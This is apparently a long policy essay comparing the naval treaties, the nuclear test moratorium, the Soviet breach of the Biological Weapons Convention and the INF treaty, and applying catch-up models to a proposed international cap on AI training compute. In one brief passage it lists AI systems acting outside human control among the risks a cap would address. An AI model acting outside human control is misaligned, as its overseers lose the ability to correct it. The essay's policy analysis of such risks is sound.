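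### A weapon without a clear purpose

None of the scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had seen a plan for using the weapons. They could only repeat what military colleagues had told them, or guess. In an all-out nuclear war, they guessed, disease might kill Americans who had survived the missiles and slow their country's recovery. In a more limited war in Europe, they thought it might disable the defenders of ports, airfields and depots. A large share of the scientists thought the real target was China, because of its large population.

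The first of these ideas made the least sense for the force that existed in 1990. Without a missile warhead, the Soviet Union could not have spread disease across the United States as the argument required. Disease would also have served no obvious further military purpose once Soviet nuclear missiles had hit American cities. Zilinskas suggests that planners expected to come out of a nuclear war worse than the Americans and wanted to even the damage afterwards. That reasoning might have helped persuade generals to support the programme in 1971, when the American lead in missiles was large, but the lead had gone by the end of the decade.

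The European case is stronger, because NATO's forces were poorly prepared for a biological attack and the Soviet Union might have gained a real advantage in the first weeks of a war. But an attack would also have risked a nuclear reply. Soviet commanders had similar doubts about chemical weapons, which they held in thousands of tons. General Andrian Danilevich, a leading Soviet strategist, said after the Cold War that chemical weapons had lost their importance once nuclear weapons arrived, and that the Soviet Union kept them only to retaliate. He did not discuss biological weapons, so it is a guess that he would have thought the same of them.

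Because the programme was secret, it also could not make other governments cautious in peacetime, as the Soviet chemical arsenal did. Soviet deception made that arsenal look stronger than it was, and it greatly worried senior American officials, including Harold Brown, who had become defence secretary by 1977. Soviet leaders had faced a choice between secrecy and deterrence decades earlier. In 1938 the defence commissar, Kliment Voroshilov, said publicly that his country was "fully prepared" to use poison gas and germs against an aggressor, and his colleagues in the Kremlin thought this was badly indiscreet.

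A secret weapon can still surprise an enemy in wartime, and Zilinskas thinks this was the programme's purpose. The Soviet Union never fought a war in which that surprise would have mattered. For almost two decades it paid for biological weapons it did not use, in addition to a nuclear arsenal that could already do most of what they were meant to do.

Soviet biologists gained more from the programme than the Soviet armed forces did. Ovchinnikov's institute and four others in the Academy of Sciences received money under secret decrees of 1973, 1981 and 1985. A recent director of the institute, who called the work "biosecurity", has praised Ovchinnikov for winning the government's support.

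### What the programme cost the Soviet Union

All the people known to have died because of the programme were Soviet. The Sverdlovsk outbreak was the worst case, and laboratory accidents killed others, including a scientist at a Siberian virus institute in 1988. The false story blaming meat probably made the outbreak harder to treat, because doctors in the city did not know what their patients had breathed in.

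The programme also took scarce scientists away from medicine. Some of their research had civilian uses, but secrecy limited how far they could share it, and Soviet hospitals remained short of ordinary drugs. The breach gave Western governments a strong reason to distrust Gorbachev just when he was asking for their help. It did less diplomatic damage than it might have, because they continued to work with him, and he signed major treaties on nuclear and conventional forces while still denying that the programme existed.

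Western governments feared in the 1990s that unpaid scientists would sell what they knew to other countries or to terrorists. Leitenberg concludes that almost none of this happened. In the best-known cases, Pasechnik took his expertise to Britain and Alibek took his to the United States. American and European aid paid former weapons scientists for civilian research and helped convert the Biopreparat and Agriculture Ministry sites. This aid gave outsiders enough access to see that the work there had become legitimate.

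### What keeping the convention cost the United States

Nixon gave up very little he wanted. His advisers had told him that biological weapons had doubtful military value, and he told his speechwriter William Safire that if anyone attacked the United States with germs, it would answer with nuclear weapons. The United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972, before the convention required it to. It had already decided it was better off without them, and the Soviet breach did not change that reasoning.

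The more serious harm was that, while the programme remained secret, American and allied forces did not know what they might have to defend themselves against. If war had broken out in Europe in the 1980s, many soldiers and civilians could have died as a result. Protecting them would have required vaccines, medicines and detectors, all of which the convention allows, and an American stockpile of biological weapons would not have helped. The Americans kept a defensive research programme throughout and could have made it larger, especially after Sverdlovsk.

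Some of the costs to the United States came after the Cold War. It helped to dismantle a large former Soviet anthrax factory in Kazakhstan, and in 2002 it cleaned up anthrax that the Soviet military had buried on the Aral Sea island. Fears about Soviet smallpox were one reason it bought enough vaccine for its whole population after the terrorist attacks of 2001. These expenses were small for a country that had gone thirty years without paying for an offensive programme.

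Defensive research also caused a problem, because much of it looks like preparation for an attack. In the years around 2000, the United States secretly rebuilt and tested a Soviet biological bomb, and built a mock factory to see whether others could do the same. It left these projects out of its annual declarations under the convention. *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind* (2026), a commentary from the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, cites them as evidence of American double standards. The secrecy was a mistake if the aim was to reassure others, but these few projects were far smaller than the Soviet programme, which had 40 to 50 facilities and a stockpile.

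The discovery of the Soviet programme led to the most serious attempt to police the convention. Governments negotiated through the 1990s to add inspections, but in 2001 the United States, which had kept to the convention, blocked the effort by refusing to support the result. It argued that inspections would expose defence work and drug companies' commercial secrets, and it doubted that they would catch a determined cheat.

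### Accusations since 2012

In February 2012 Vladimir Putin published an essay on defence that listed "genetic" weapons among those that countries would develop in the more distant future. The next month his defence minister promised to carry out the tasks in the essay. Leitenberg and Zilinskas found this troubling, since it is hard to imagine a genetic weapon that the convention would allow. But Putin did not say plainly that Russia would build one, and Russia never clarified what he meant. In 2014 Leitenberg thought there was no way of knowing whether the three military laboratories were still working on weapons.

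For years the American government questioned Russia's compliance. In April 2021 it stated explicitly for the first time that Russia had an offensive programme, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, an article in a Georgetown University journal. The State Department (2025) repeated the finding in its April compliance report and said that Russia had absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it. It described the present programme as highly capable and able to produce and deploy biological agents for a range of military purposes.

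The public evidence is too weak to establish this conclusion. The report cites costly renovation at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad, near Moscow, which once worked on viruses as weapons. It also notes that Russia has never mentioned its military sites in its declarations and has made it a crime to disclose information about the Soviet programme. This could indicate either a weapons programme or a defensive one run by a very secretive army. The American government presumably has classified evidence as well. It was right about the Soviet Union in 1984, when its public case was also weak, but that does not prove it is right now. The two governments held no talks about the accusation in 2024, and the United States instead imposed sanctions on several Russian institutes and companies.

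Russia denies having or developing biological weapons, as NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* records. Since Putin first took power, its officials have also taken back Yeltsin's admission and claimed that the Soviet programme was purely defensive. When the 2021 finding appeared, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova dismissed the American report as "information noise", according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*.

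Russia has made accusations of its own, mainly about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine. In 2022 it became the first country to lodge a formal complaint with the Security Council under the convention. Only China voted with it for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

Russia repeated the charge in June 2026, after the American director of national intelligence released documents on more than 120 American-funded laboratories abroad, over 40 of them in Ukraine. Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026) reports that Russia's Defence Ministry pointed to a map of Ukrainian laboratories that had studied plague, anthrax and other dangerous diseases. In October, according to RIA Novosti's *МИД* (2026), a Russian Foreign Ministry official said that the Pentagon had supported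 work in Ukraine on parts of biological weapons, and that the work might be continuing.

Studying a dangerous disease does not break the convention, which bans agents according to their purpose and quantity. Many countries need such laboratories to deal with natural outbreaks, and the American funding in Ukraine grew out of the effort to secure what the Soviet programme had left behind. The Russian International Affairs Council also mentions a claim that one laboratory holds an old Soviet stockpile of biological weapons. This would be more serious if true, but the council's commentary offers no proof. Moscow's record also weakens its case. From 1949 until the late 1980s it repeatedly accused the United States of using biological weapons, and Leitenberg found that all of these accusations were fabrications.

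Without inspectors, neither side has a good way to settle the argument. Only 100 of the convention's 189 parties submitted their annual declarations in 2026. In March, DiNanno (2026) told the Senate in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department* that the United States was now working to strengthen the convention's enforcement.

Early that October an employee of a Russian plague research institute died, and Russian officials gave conflicting accounts, according to the Atlantic Council's *Five things to know about the death at Russia’s anti-plague laboratory* (2026). The State Department formally asked Moscow for more information (Knox, *State Department requests additional information from Moscow on plague*, 2026). Plague occurs naturally in parts of Russia, and a death at an institute that studies it is not in itself a sign of weapons work.

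## What decided who gained in the three cases

Only in biological weapons did the state that moved first keep a clear lead for long, and there the United States had stopped competing.

| | Naval treaties | Nuclear test moratorium | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the limit failed | Withdrawal on two years' notice | Tests two days after an announcement | Secret breach |
| Head start | Overweight cruisers, ships designed for conversion | A prepared test series | 14½ years of secret work |
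| Response time | Over six years to a new battleship | 16 days underground, almost eight months in the atmosphere | No matching build-up |
| Capacity of the compliant side | Well over three times Japan's, by Japanese estimates | Ample, but with little left for atmospheric tests | Could probably have rebuilt some weapons within a few years |
| Use made of the advantage | Six months of victories, mostly with older ships | Pressure over Berlin, which failed | None known |
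| Ahead at the start | United States and Britain | United States | Soviet Union, once the Americans had destroyed their stocks |
| Ahead later | United States, by far (1944) | United States overall, Soviet Union in the heaviest warheads (1963) | Soviet Union, in these weapons only (1989) |

The longest warning produced the slowest response, partly because the treaties forbade starting a battleship before 1937.

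### How long a head start lasts

A simple model shows how these quantities combine. Let h be the first state's head start, in units of capability such as ships, and r the others' response time in years. The first state adds v units a year, and the others add c units a year once they begin. During the delay the lead grows to h + v·r, and after that it shrinks by c − v units a year. The others therefore draw level after

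r + (h + v·r)/(c − v)

years if c is larger than v, and otherwise never.

Suppose the head start is 2 units, the response time is half a year, and the two sides build 1 and 3 units a year. The lead grows to 2.5 units and then shrinks by 2 a year, so the others draw level after 1.75 years. Halving or doubling one input at a time gives these results:

| Input changed | Years to draw level if halved | Years to draw level if doubled |
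|---|---|---|
| Head start (h = 2) | 1.25 | 2.75 |
| Response time (r = 0.5) | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| First state's building rate (v = 1) | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| Others' building rate (c = 3) | 5.5 | 1.0 |

The other states' building rate matters most, and its effect gets much stronger as that rate approaches the first state's. At 1.25 units a year, catching up would take ten and a half years.

A month's delay in detection prolongs the first state's lead as much as a month's delay in response. Suppose the two sides start level and the first state builds for s years before anyone notices, so that h = v·s. Its lead then lasts (s + r) × c/(c − v) years from the day it began building. If the others build three times as fast, each month of either delay extends the lead by a month and a half.

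The model leaves out a lot, most importantly whether the first state can use its lead before the other catches up. It also assumes that capability grows steadily, which fits tonnage better than warhead design, where Bethe's group expected both countries to end up at about the same level. h can also be negative, as it was when the Soviet Union resumed testing while behind in most classes of warhead, so its first gains only narrowed the gap.

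The model also leaves out a risk that a high American building rate creates for the Americans. Greater American capacity shortened Japan's lead, and a state that expects to lose its lead soon has a reason to use it quickly, as Japan did in 1941.

### Productive capacity

American industrial capacity influenced the naval balance in 1921, while most of it was still unused. When the American delegates in Washington would not move from 60 percent, senior officers in Tokyo told Tomosaburo Kato that they considered 70 percent "absolutely mandatory". They then gave up that demand because they thought a failed conference would lead to a building race in which Japan could not match American numbers. Costlow quotes their reply and President Harding's plan to speak sweetly to the other powers first and threaten them with a race if that did not work. By 1944, the same industrial strength had put the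 United States ahead at sea.

Capacity explains much less about the years in between. The c in the formula is the rate at which a country actually builds, and American politicians kept it low. In 1936, the United States did not plan to reach even its permitted strength until 1942, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012). Henry Stimson, who led the American delegation to the London conference of 1930, later blamed the slow building on Congress and the president, who had public support, rather than on the treaty. He was defending his own work, but his account is supported by the fact that the United States had not built all the ships it was allowed.

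The other two cases fit less well. In 1961 the United States was richer than the Soviet Union and had far more bombers and missiles, but it still could not carry out a useful atmospheric test for months. The United States was also the richest country in the world when it fell behind in biological weapons, and it stayed behind for two decades because it chose not to build any.

In *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, Dodge (2026) argues that such choices are part of a pattern in which the United States keeps treaties to the letter, and often limits itself further to respect their "spirit", while its adversaries ignore them when they become inconvenient. She thinks this has harmed American security for a century. The naval and testing cases support her point about extra restraint. Lasting harm is harder to find, since the United States finished both races in a strong position and had not wanted the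 biological weapons it gave up.

Dodge has better examples from nuclear forces. The Soviet Union greatly increased the number and power of its strategic warheads after the 1972 agreements, and China began a large nuclear build-up after the United States cut its own forces. But these rivals were mostly building what no agreement forbade, so the examples are stronger evidence of what the limits covered than of who kept them.

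### Readiness

The effect of readiness is clearest in the testing case. The United States needed only weeks to resume testing in Nevada because it had kept the site partly ready, but it needed months in the Pacific, where it had made no such preparations.

Readiness also matters more to a rich country than one might expect, because as c grows, the second part of the formula shrinks towards zero and the time to draw level approaches r. A state that can build thirty times as fast as its rival still has to wait for its first results. Such a state may well gain more by spending on a faster start than on extra factories.

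But readiness doesn't explain who came out ahead in two of the three cases. Japan was better prepared than its rivals for the end of the naval treaties but still lost, because the race lasted long enough for building rates to matter more. The Soviet biological factories were perhaps the most prepared of all, but they never received the order to start production.

### Detection without a response

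In January 1961, eight months before the Soviet Union resumed testing, the American strategist Fred Iklé published an article called "After Detection—What?" Most of the debate about a test ban then concerned seismometers and control posts. Iklé argued that catching a violator achieves little unless the other parties can and will respond, because a government thinking of cheating will also think about how to discourage, avoid or absorb their response. He had already made this case in a RAND study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé 1960), which compared world opinion, political reactions and military measures as possible deterrents.

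Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, distinguishes restorative from punitive responses to a violation. A restorative response returns the military balance to where it would have been without the agreement, while a punitive response leaves the violator worse off than that. Iklé thought restoration alone was a weak deterrent, since the violator can reason "heads you lose, tails we're even".

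Suppose, for illustration, that successful cheating is worth 10 to a state and the others have a 90 percent chance of catching it. If they respond only by restoring the balance, the state loses nothing when caught and gains 1 on average. If they also impose a loss of 2, it loses 0.8 on average. A fairly small penalty is therefore enough when detection is likely, but without one, cheating is worthwhile even if detection is excellent. In practice cheating also costs money, so restoration is a somewhat better deterrent than Iklé's phrase implies.

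States that punish a violation have to spend more on defence and accept the risk of a faster arms race, which Iklé called a "double sacrifice". He also expected the injured government to hesitate if it had larger policies to protect. Britain hesitated for this reason over the Italian cruiser Gorizia, as did the American and British governments over Biopreparat in 1990. Kennedy's underground and atmospheric tests were mostly restorative rather than punitive, though he also refused any further moratorium without inspection.

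The clearest support for Iklé is the huge radar that the Soviet Union built near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, in the early 1980s. It broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 and was almost impossible to hide. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, conclude that the likelihood of detection did not deter the Soviet leaders, because they expected to be able to tolerate the American response. The United States insisted for more than six years that the radar be removed and eventually succeeded, though it probably also needed the change of leadership in Moscow.

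Iklé's argument explains why states cheat better than it explains who gains. The United States took no military action against the Soviet biological programme and lost little. It was slow to respond to Japan and still won. A strong response can also do more harm than the violation. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, note that the United States negotiated a major missile treaty with the Soviet Union in 1987 while the Krasnoyarsk dispute was still unresolved. They also think an agreement can be worth keeping after a violation if it provides information. Their example is the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights over its members' territory and helped the United States follow Russian military activity around Ukraine in 2014.

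### The price of transparency

None of the three agreements had inspectors. Inspections might have shortened the time a violator could build unnoticed. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why states so often refuse inspections.

Their model has two states, one that might arm and one that watches it. An agreement has to meet two conditions. The chance of catching a breach must be high enough to deter one, and what the watching state learns must not help it so much in a war or an arms race that it would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. Inspectors improve the chance of catching a breach, but they may also learn where a country is weak. If no level of access meets both conditions, the two states make no agreement.

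This fits the period between the world wars well, when the powers limited their navies but not their armies or air forces. Large warships took years to build in open yards, and the British Admiralty considered inspection "clearly unnecessary" for checking how many ships a navy had or how big their guns were. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, because a country could quickly call up conscripts or convert civilian aircraft. Britain did not want France to discover how low British military stocks were, since Britain had promised to help defend France against Germany. American officials worried that inspectors would show Japan how weakly the United States held the Philippines.

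The Admiralty was somewhat overconfident, since outsiders missed so much excess tonnage. But Coe and Vaynman's main point still holds, because nobody could have hidden an extra fleet.

The Biological Weapons Convention fits their theory less well. The theory implies that states should refuse to limit a weapon that is small, easy to hide and similar to civilian work unless they can inspect it, but the convention came into force without inspections. The most likely explanation is that Nixon had already decided to give the weapons up, so the United States did not much depend on Soviet compliance. The theory better explains the American refusal of inspections in 2001, which was partly meant to protect defence work.

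One of their results seems to contradict the catch-up model. They find that if monitoring were perfect and revealed nothing else, an agreement would be worth making however fast one state could arm and however slowly the other could respond. The watching state would see a breach at once and could react just as it would have without an agreement, and it would have saved money in the meantime. This holds only if years of compliance do not slow its reaction. The American organisation for atmospheric tests and the British gun and armour makers both shrank while the limits held. An agreement can therefore raise r while inspectors lower s, and a state that negotiates hard over inspections but neglects its own readiness may gain nothing overall.

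### The usefulness of the weapon

The Soviet lead in biological weapons lasted longer than any other in these cases and was probably worth the least. The weapons' limited usefulness explains this better than capacity, readiness or detection, and it also explains why the United States did not need to respond militarily to the breach.

In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre draw a related conclusion from a much longer list of historical limits, finding that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable. Most governments have renounced chemical weapons, while the nuclear powers have kept their far more destructive bombs. Lamberth and Scharre also stress reciprocity, the fear that others will answer a violation in kind. They cite the political scientist James Morrow's study of 48 wars, which found that when one side broke the laws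 of war the other almost always did too, and that "unilateral restraint is rare".

American compliance with the biological convention was such a rare case, at least from 1984. By then the United States had formally accused the Soviet Union of violating it, but still did not restart its own programme. It was easier for the United States to be patient because it did not want biological weapons.

However, a weapon's usefulness is a poor guide to who will cheat. The Soviet Union hid thousands of scientists in Biopreparat even though biological weapons had little military value. Its biologists wanted money and its officers wanted to save their directorate, and neither goal required a weapon that could win a war. The naval powers considered battleships their most important weapons, yet they accepted limits on them for almost fifteen years.

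Governments have to judge in advance how useful a weapon will be, and they are often wrong, as Japan was about its giant battleships. A weapon's value also depends on what else a state has. Biological weapons added little to the Soviet nuclear arsenal, but they might have been worth much more to a country without one.

### How far three cases can go

Three cases are too few to separate the effects of four possible causes. The United States was also the main compliant state in all three. It had the world's largest economy and was protected by two oceans, so it could recover from a late start that might have ruined a smaller country.

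Germany's evasion of the Versailles treaty, which disarmed it after the First World War, shows the danger. Koch and colleagues find that Britain and France were tired of enforcing the treaty by 1927 and often disagreed about how to do it, which Germany exploited. In the 1930s they agreed more often, but they agreed not to act. Germany overran France in 1940. German rearmament was not the only reason, but in this case the compliant side did not have years to catch up.

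Two much larger events affected the outcomes. The war in Europe led Congress to order most of the American fleet that beat Japan, and nobody knows how much it would have ordered in peacetime. The Soviet Union collapsed within about two years of Pasechnik's defection, so the biological programme was never exposed for long while the state behind it was still strong.

The choice of cases is also skewed, since all three limits failed. Koch and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their four cases, though they add that agreements nobody violated are rare. Violations that stayed secret are also missing. A programme like the Soviet one, but without a defector like Pasechnik, would look like compliance today. Such a programme probably did not win anyone a war, because using the weapons would tend to expose it, but it might have shaped a government's plans or confidence without historians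 noticing.

### The end of the INF missile treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which Egel and Vaynman mention, offers a further check. It banned American and Soviet missiles launched from the ground with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 of them. Satellites could not reliably count these small, mobile missiles, so this treaty did include inspections. Coe and Vaynman describe how the two governments made the inspections acceptable by dropping the idea of access to any site at any time. At one factory, inspectors could use a sensor that recognised banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones. The inspections ended in 2001.

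Russia may have decided to break the treaty as early as 2007, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The INF Treaty Officially Died Today*. The United States alleges that Russia exploited an exception for testing sea- and air-launched missiles. According to a summary of the allegation by SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, Russia fired a new cruise missile a long distance from a fixed launcher, which the exception allowed, then a short distance from a mobile one, and used the combined results to develop a banned weapon. Russia has always denied this.

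American officials had raised the matter privately since 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, and they accused Russia publicly in July 2014. By the time the United States left the treaty in August 2019, the Federation of American Scientists estimated that Russia had 16 launchers and 64 missiles, plus spares.

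The United States had no comparable missile ready. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty* (2019) reports that the country planned to test a ground-launched version of its Tomahawk cruise missile that month and might deploy it 18 months later. A new ballistic missile would take at least five years. Converting the Tomahawk was fairly simple, so the shortage came more from a lack of preparation than from a lack of industrial capacity, and the government had already spent five years trying to bring Russia back into compliance.

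Even then the response in Europe was slow. In 2024 the United States and Germany agreed to station Tomahawks in Germany temporarily from 2026, but the United States later dropped the plan, as Xinhua's *Germany to buy Tomahawk cruise missiles from U.S.* (2026) reports. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, blamed this on arsenals depleted by the wars in Iran and Ukraine, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US approves sale of Tomahawk missiles to Germany*. In July 2026 he announced that Germany would buy the missiles itself.

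Russia, meanwhile, went further, firing a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, Oreshnik, at a factory in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024. Lewis (2025), in *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus*, puts its range at around 3,500 kilometres with several warheads. He and his colleagues identified a former airfield near the Russian border as its likely base in Belarus.

This case fits the catch-up model if c is close to zero, as it was for American warships in the 1920s. Russia has probably kept its lead in this class of missile in Europe because its rivals prioritized other weapons. They could do so partly because the treaty never covered missiles launched from ships and aircraft, which can reach many of the same targets. Supporters of land-based missiles, however, consider ships and aircraft more expensive and more vulnerable.

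A country outside the agreement mattered more in the INF case than in the other cases. China never joined the treaty and built thousands of land-based missiles of the kinds the treaty banned, so complying may have hurt the United States militarily more in Asia than in Europe. President Trump cited both the Russian violation and China as reasons for leaving.

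## What the cases suggest about a limit on AI training

A compute cap would be an agreed limit on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system. Training means adjusting the billions of numbers inside a model until it performs well. Developers of the most capable models do this on thousands of specialised chips, often for months. No international cap exists, but researchers have proposed designs for one, and these raise much the same questions about head starts and response times as the naval treaties and the test moratorium did.

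### What a cap would leave free

Governments could plausibly police a cap on AI training because large training runs need scarce chips, a lot of electricity and big buildings. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for the AI company Anthropic, called advanced chips and the tools for making them the most significant controllable factor in whether China catches up with the United States. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has an interest in this view, but a cap would make little sense if chips were easy to replace.

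Under a cap on training, much else could keep growing. Companies run finished models on the same kinds of chips they use for training, so they could go on building data centres. Researchers could improve algorithms to get more capability from the same computing power. Developers could hire staff and keep models they had trained before the cap but never released. A country might therefore leave a cap with far more capacity than it had when it joined, without breaking any rule.

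The drafters would also have to decide which kinds of training to count. Most of the computing in early language models went into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text but had capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks. Anthropic has pointed out that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards reinforcement learning. Counting all training would remove that incentive, but either limit would give developers time to look for better training methods.

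OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would help but warn that developers could game it. For example, a model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text poorly and might still be extremely capable. Such a model would comply only on paper, as some cruisers classed as light did under arms limitation agreements.

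### A ban on large training runs

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose halting the development of AI much smarter than people, possibly for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit whose researchers think such AI would probably cause human extinction if companies built it soon. Their agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The limit is strict enough to rule out training runs like that of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in early 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

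The United States and China would lead the agreement and press other countries to join. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Assuming each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about two years to reach the banned level. A cheat would therefore need many small clusters or a large hidden one.

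The agreement would also restrict research, which neither the naval treaties nor the Biological Weapons Convention did. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run at the legal limit could match DeepSeek-R1 after about 15 months. After four years, it could match a run that would have needed 81 times as much computing power at the start. A single discovery can also bring a sudden jump. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought about as much progress as two ordinary years.

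The same estimate suggests that small evasions would matter little. A developer that exceeded the cap by 30 percent, as Japan's cruisers exceeded their weight limit, would gain about as much as everyone would from three months of algorithmic progress.

The research ban makes the limit on training last, but the ban would be much harder to police. Scher and colleagues think it is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and inspectors could interview them and encourage whistleblowers. But the Soviet Union employed a comparable number of people in its biological weapons programme and kept their work largely secret for more than fourteen years.

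### Why four months' notice

Scher and colleagues would keep their agreement until the danger had passed. Finke proposes a five-year term, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the cap. These would have to cover AI systems acting outside human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on these conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement for two more years or end it.

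A party could leave earlier, on four months' notice, if it cited extraordinary events. Finke bases the four months on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre to house them. Members would need to be able to leave the agreement in time to stay ahead of that country. The fastest planned construction time for the largest data centres is 12 months, but one developer finished a frontier facility in about four, so Finke uses the shorter figure. The calculation assumes that construction will not get faster and that members cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's build-up.

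A notice period that suits this case may not suit others. If China gave notice, four months would probably be plenty for the United States with suitable data centres already standing, but would cover only a third of the 12 months needed to build new ones. A longer period would help members watch each other but would delay their response to the outsider.

Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if every country able to develop frontier AI joined, citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. Any party could end that treaty, but not before the end of 1936, so its record better supports a guaranteed minimum term than a ban on withdrawal.

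### Leaving openly, restarting first and training in secret

China resembles the Japan of the naval treaties more than the United States does, because it is behind and has less access to the most important industrial input. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Suppose China spent the years of a cap building data centres to run existing models, and then gave notice of withdrawal. It would lead when the cap ended only if better algorithms had made up the seven months or the United States had let its own capacity run down. To keep the lead, it would also need to train new models at least as fast as the Americans could.

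Whether China wanted to leave would depend partly on how it expected the race to turn out. Anthropic has described two possibilities for 2028: democracies have a commanding lead, or China is close to the frontier. The company wants the American government to bring about the first by tightening chip controls. According to a summary by gu-log (2026), it thinks the United States and its allies could then be 12 to 24 months ahead, though smuggled chips and training on the output of American models are helping China keep up.

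If Chinese leaders believed this forecast, a cap that froze the gap at seven months would be a good deal for them, much as the 1922 limits were for Japan. But if export controls continued under the cap, China's share of the world's chips would keep shrinking, and so would its chances in any later race. That would give China a reason to leave early, as Japan did when its share of naval strength was about to decline.

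A state that followed the Soviet example of 1961 would lawfully prepare its data, code, staff and chips, then restart training before its rival. It could begin the day an informal pledge collapsed. Finke sees a similar problem with any fixed end date, because developers who expect the limit to lapse can spend the last months preparing. If China progressed at the normal pace, it would need a seven-month head start to catch up with the United States. It would still be well behind if the Americans restarted 16 days after it did, as with underground tests, but would pull ahead if they took almost eight months, as with atmospheric tests.

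A secret programme would have to hide its chips, power supply and staff for long enough to get ahead. At the normal pace, it would need seven months to match the American models that existed when the cap began. A hidden project would probably have fewer chips, and at half that pace it would need 14 months. The Soviet biological programme stayed largely hidden for more than ten times as long. But a laboratory that makes germs can pass as a vaccine factory, while a large cluster of AI chips draws a lot of power wherever it is.

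A secret model could also be more useful than a secret stock of anthrax. A government could use the model to write software, look for weaknesses in foreign computer networks or do research, and outsiders might never learn where the results came from.

### A worked example

The catch-up model from the naval and testing cases can show which of these conditions matters most. Progress here is measured in months at the pace of the leading developers before the cap. The example assumes that:

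- China starts seven months behind, and the cap freezes that gap.
- China then trains in secret for 12 months at the normal pace.
- The United States needs four months after discovering this to start making progress again.
- It then advances one and a half times as fast as China.

The seven-month and four-month figures come from Finke, and the four months are how long the fastest data centre took to build. The 12 months of secrecy and both rates of progress are guesses.

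China is five months ahead when the Americans find out and nine months ahead when they restart. The Americans then gain half a month every month, so they draw level 22 months after the discovery. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption | Changed from | Changed to | Months until the United States draws level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap at the start | 7 months | none | 36 |
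| Secret training | 12 months | 6 months | 10 |
| Secret training | 12 months | 24 months | 46 |
| American response time | 4 months | 1 month | 13 |
| American response time | 4 months | 12 months | 46 |
| Chinese pace | normal | half | 5 |
| American pace | 1.5 times normal | 3 times normal | 8.5 |
| American pace | 1.5 times normal | 1.25 times normal | 40 |
| American pace | 1.5 times normal | normal | never |

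The last row matters most because only the relative pace decides whether the United States catches up, yet it is the assumption with the least evidence. Finke assumes the gap between the two countries stays at seven months, which means they advance equally fast and, in the model, the United States never catches up. That is probably too pessimistic. Part of China's pace comes from learning from newer American models, and under a cap there would be no newer ones. A hidden project would also have fewer chips than China's companies have now.

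Algorithmic progress mostly affects how long a cap stays safe. If the computing power needed for a given capability kept falling by two-thirds each year, a hidden cluster with a ninth of the chips needed today would be large enough in two years, and monitors would have to find smaller and smaller sites. A cap without limits on research therefore gets easier to cheat on every year, even if the violator never obtains another chip.

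If the United States were the one to train in secret, its lead would grow from seven months to 19 after a year. To catch up, China would have to advance faster than the Americans, probably with fewer chips. So the same breach would be much more dangerous to China, which might reasonably demand stricter monitoring than the United States thought necessary.

### AI that speeds up its own research

Unlike battleships, AI systems now do some of the work of developing their successors. The best public evidence on how much they do comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees.

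METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI and sees no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

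At the middle of this range, a secret project would advance at twice the old pace and close the worked example's seven-month gap in three and a half months. Across METR's whole range, closing the gap would take between about two and a half and six and a half months. In practice, a hidden project would probably take longer, because Anthropic had its best models and a great many chips to work with.

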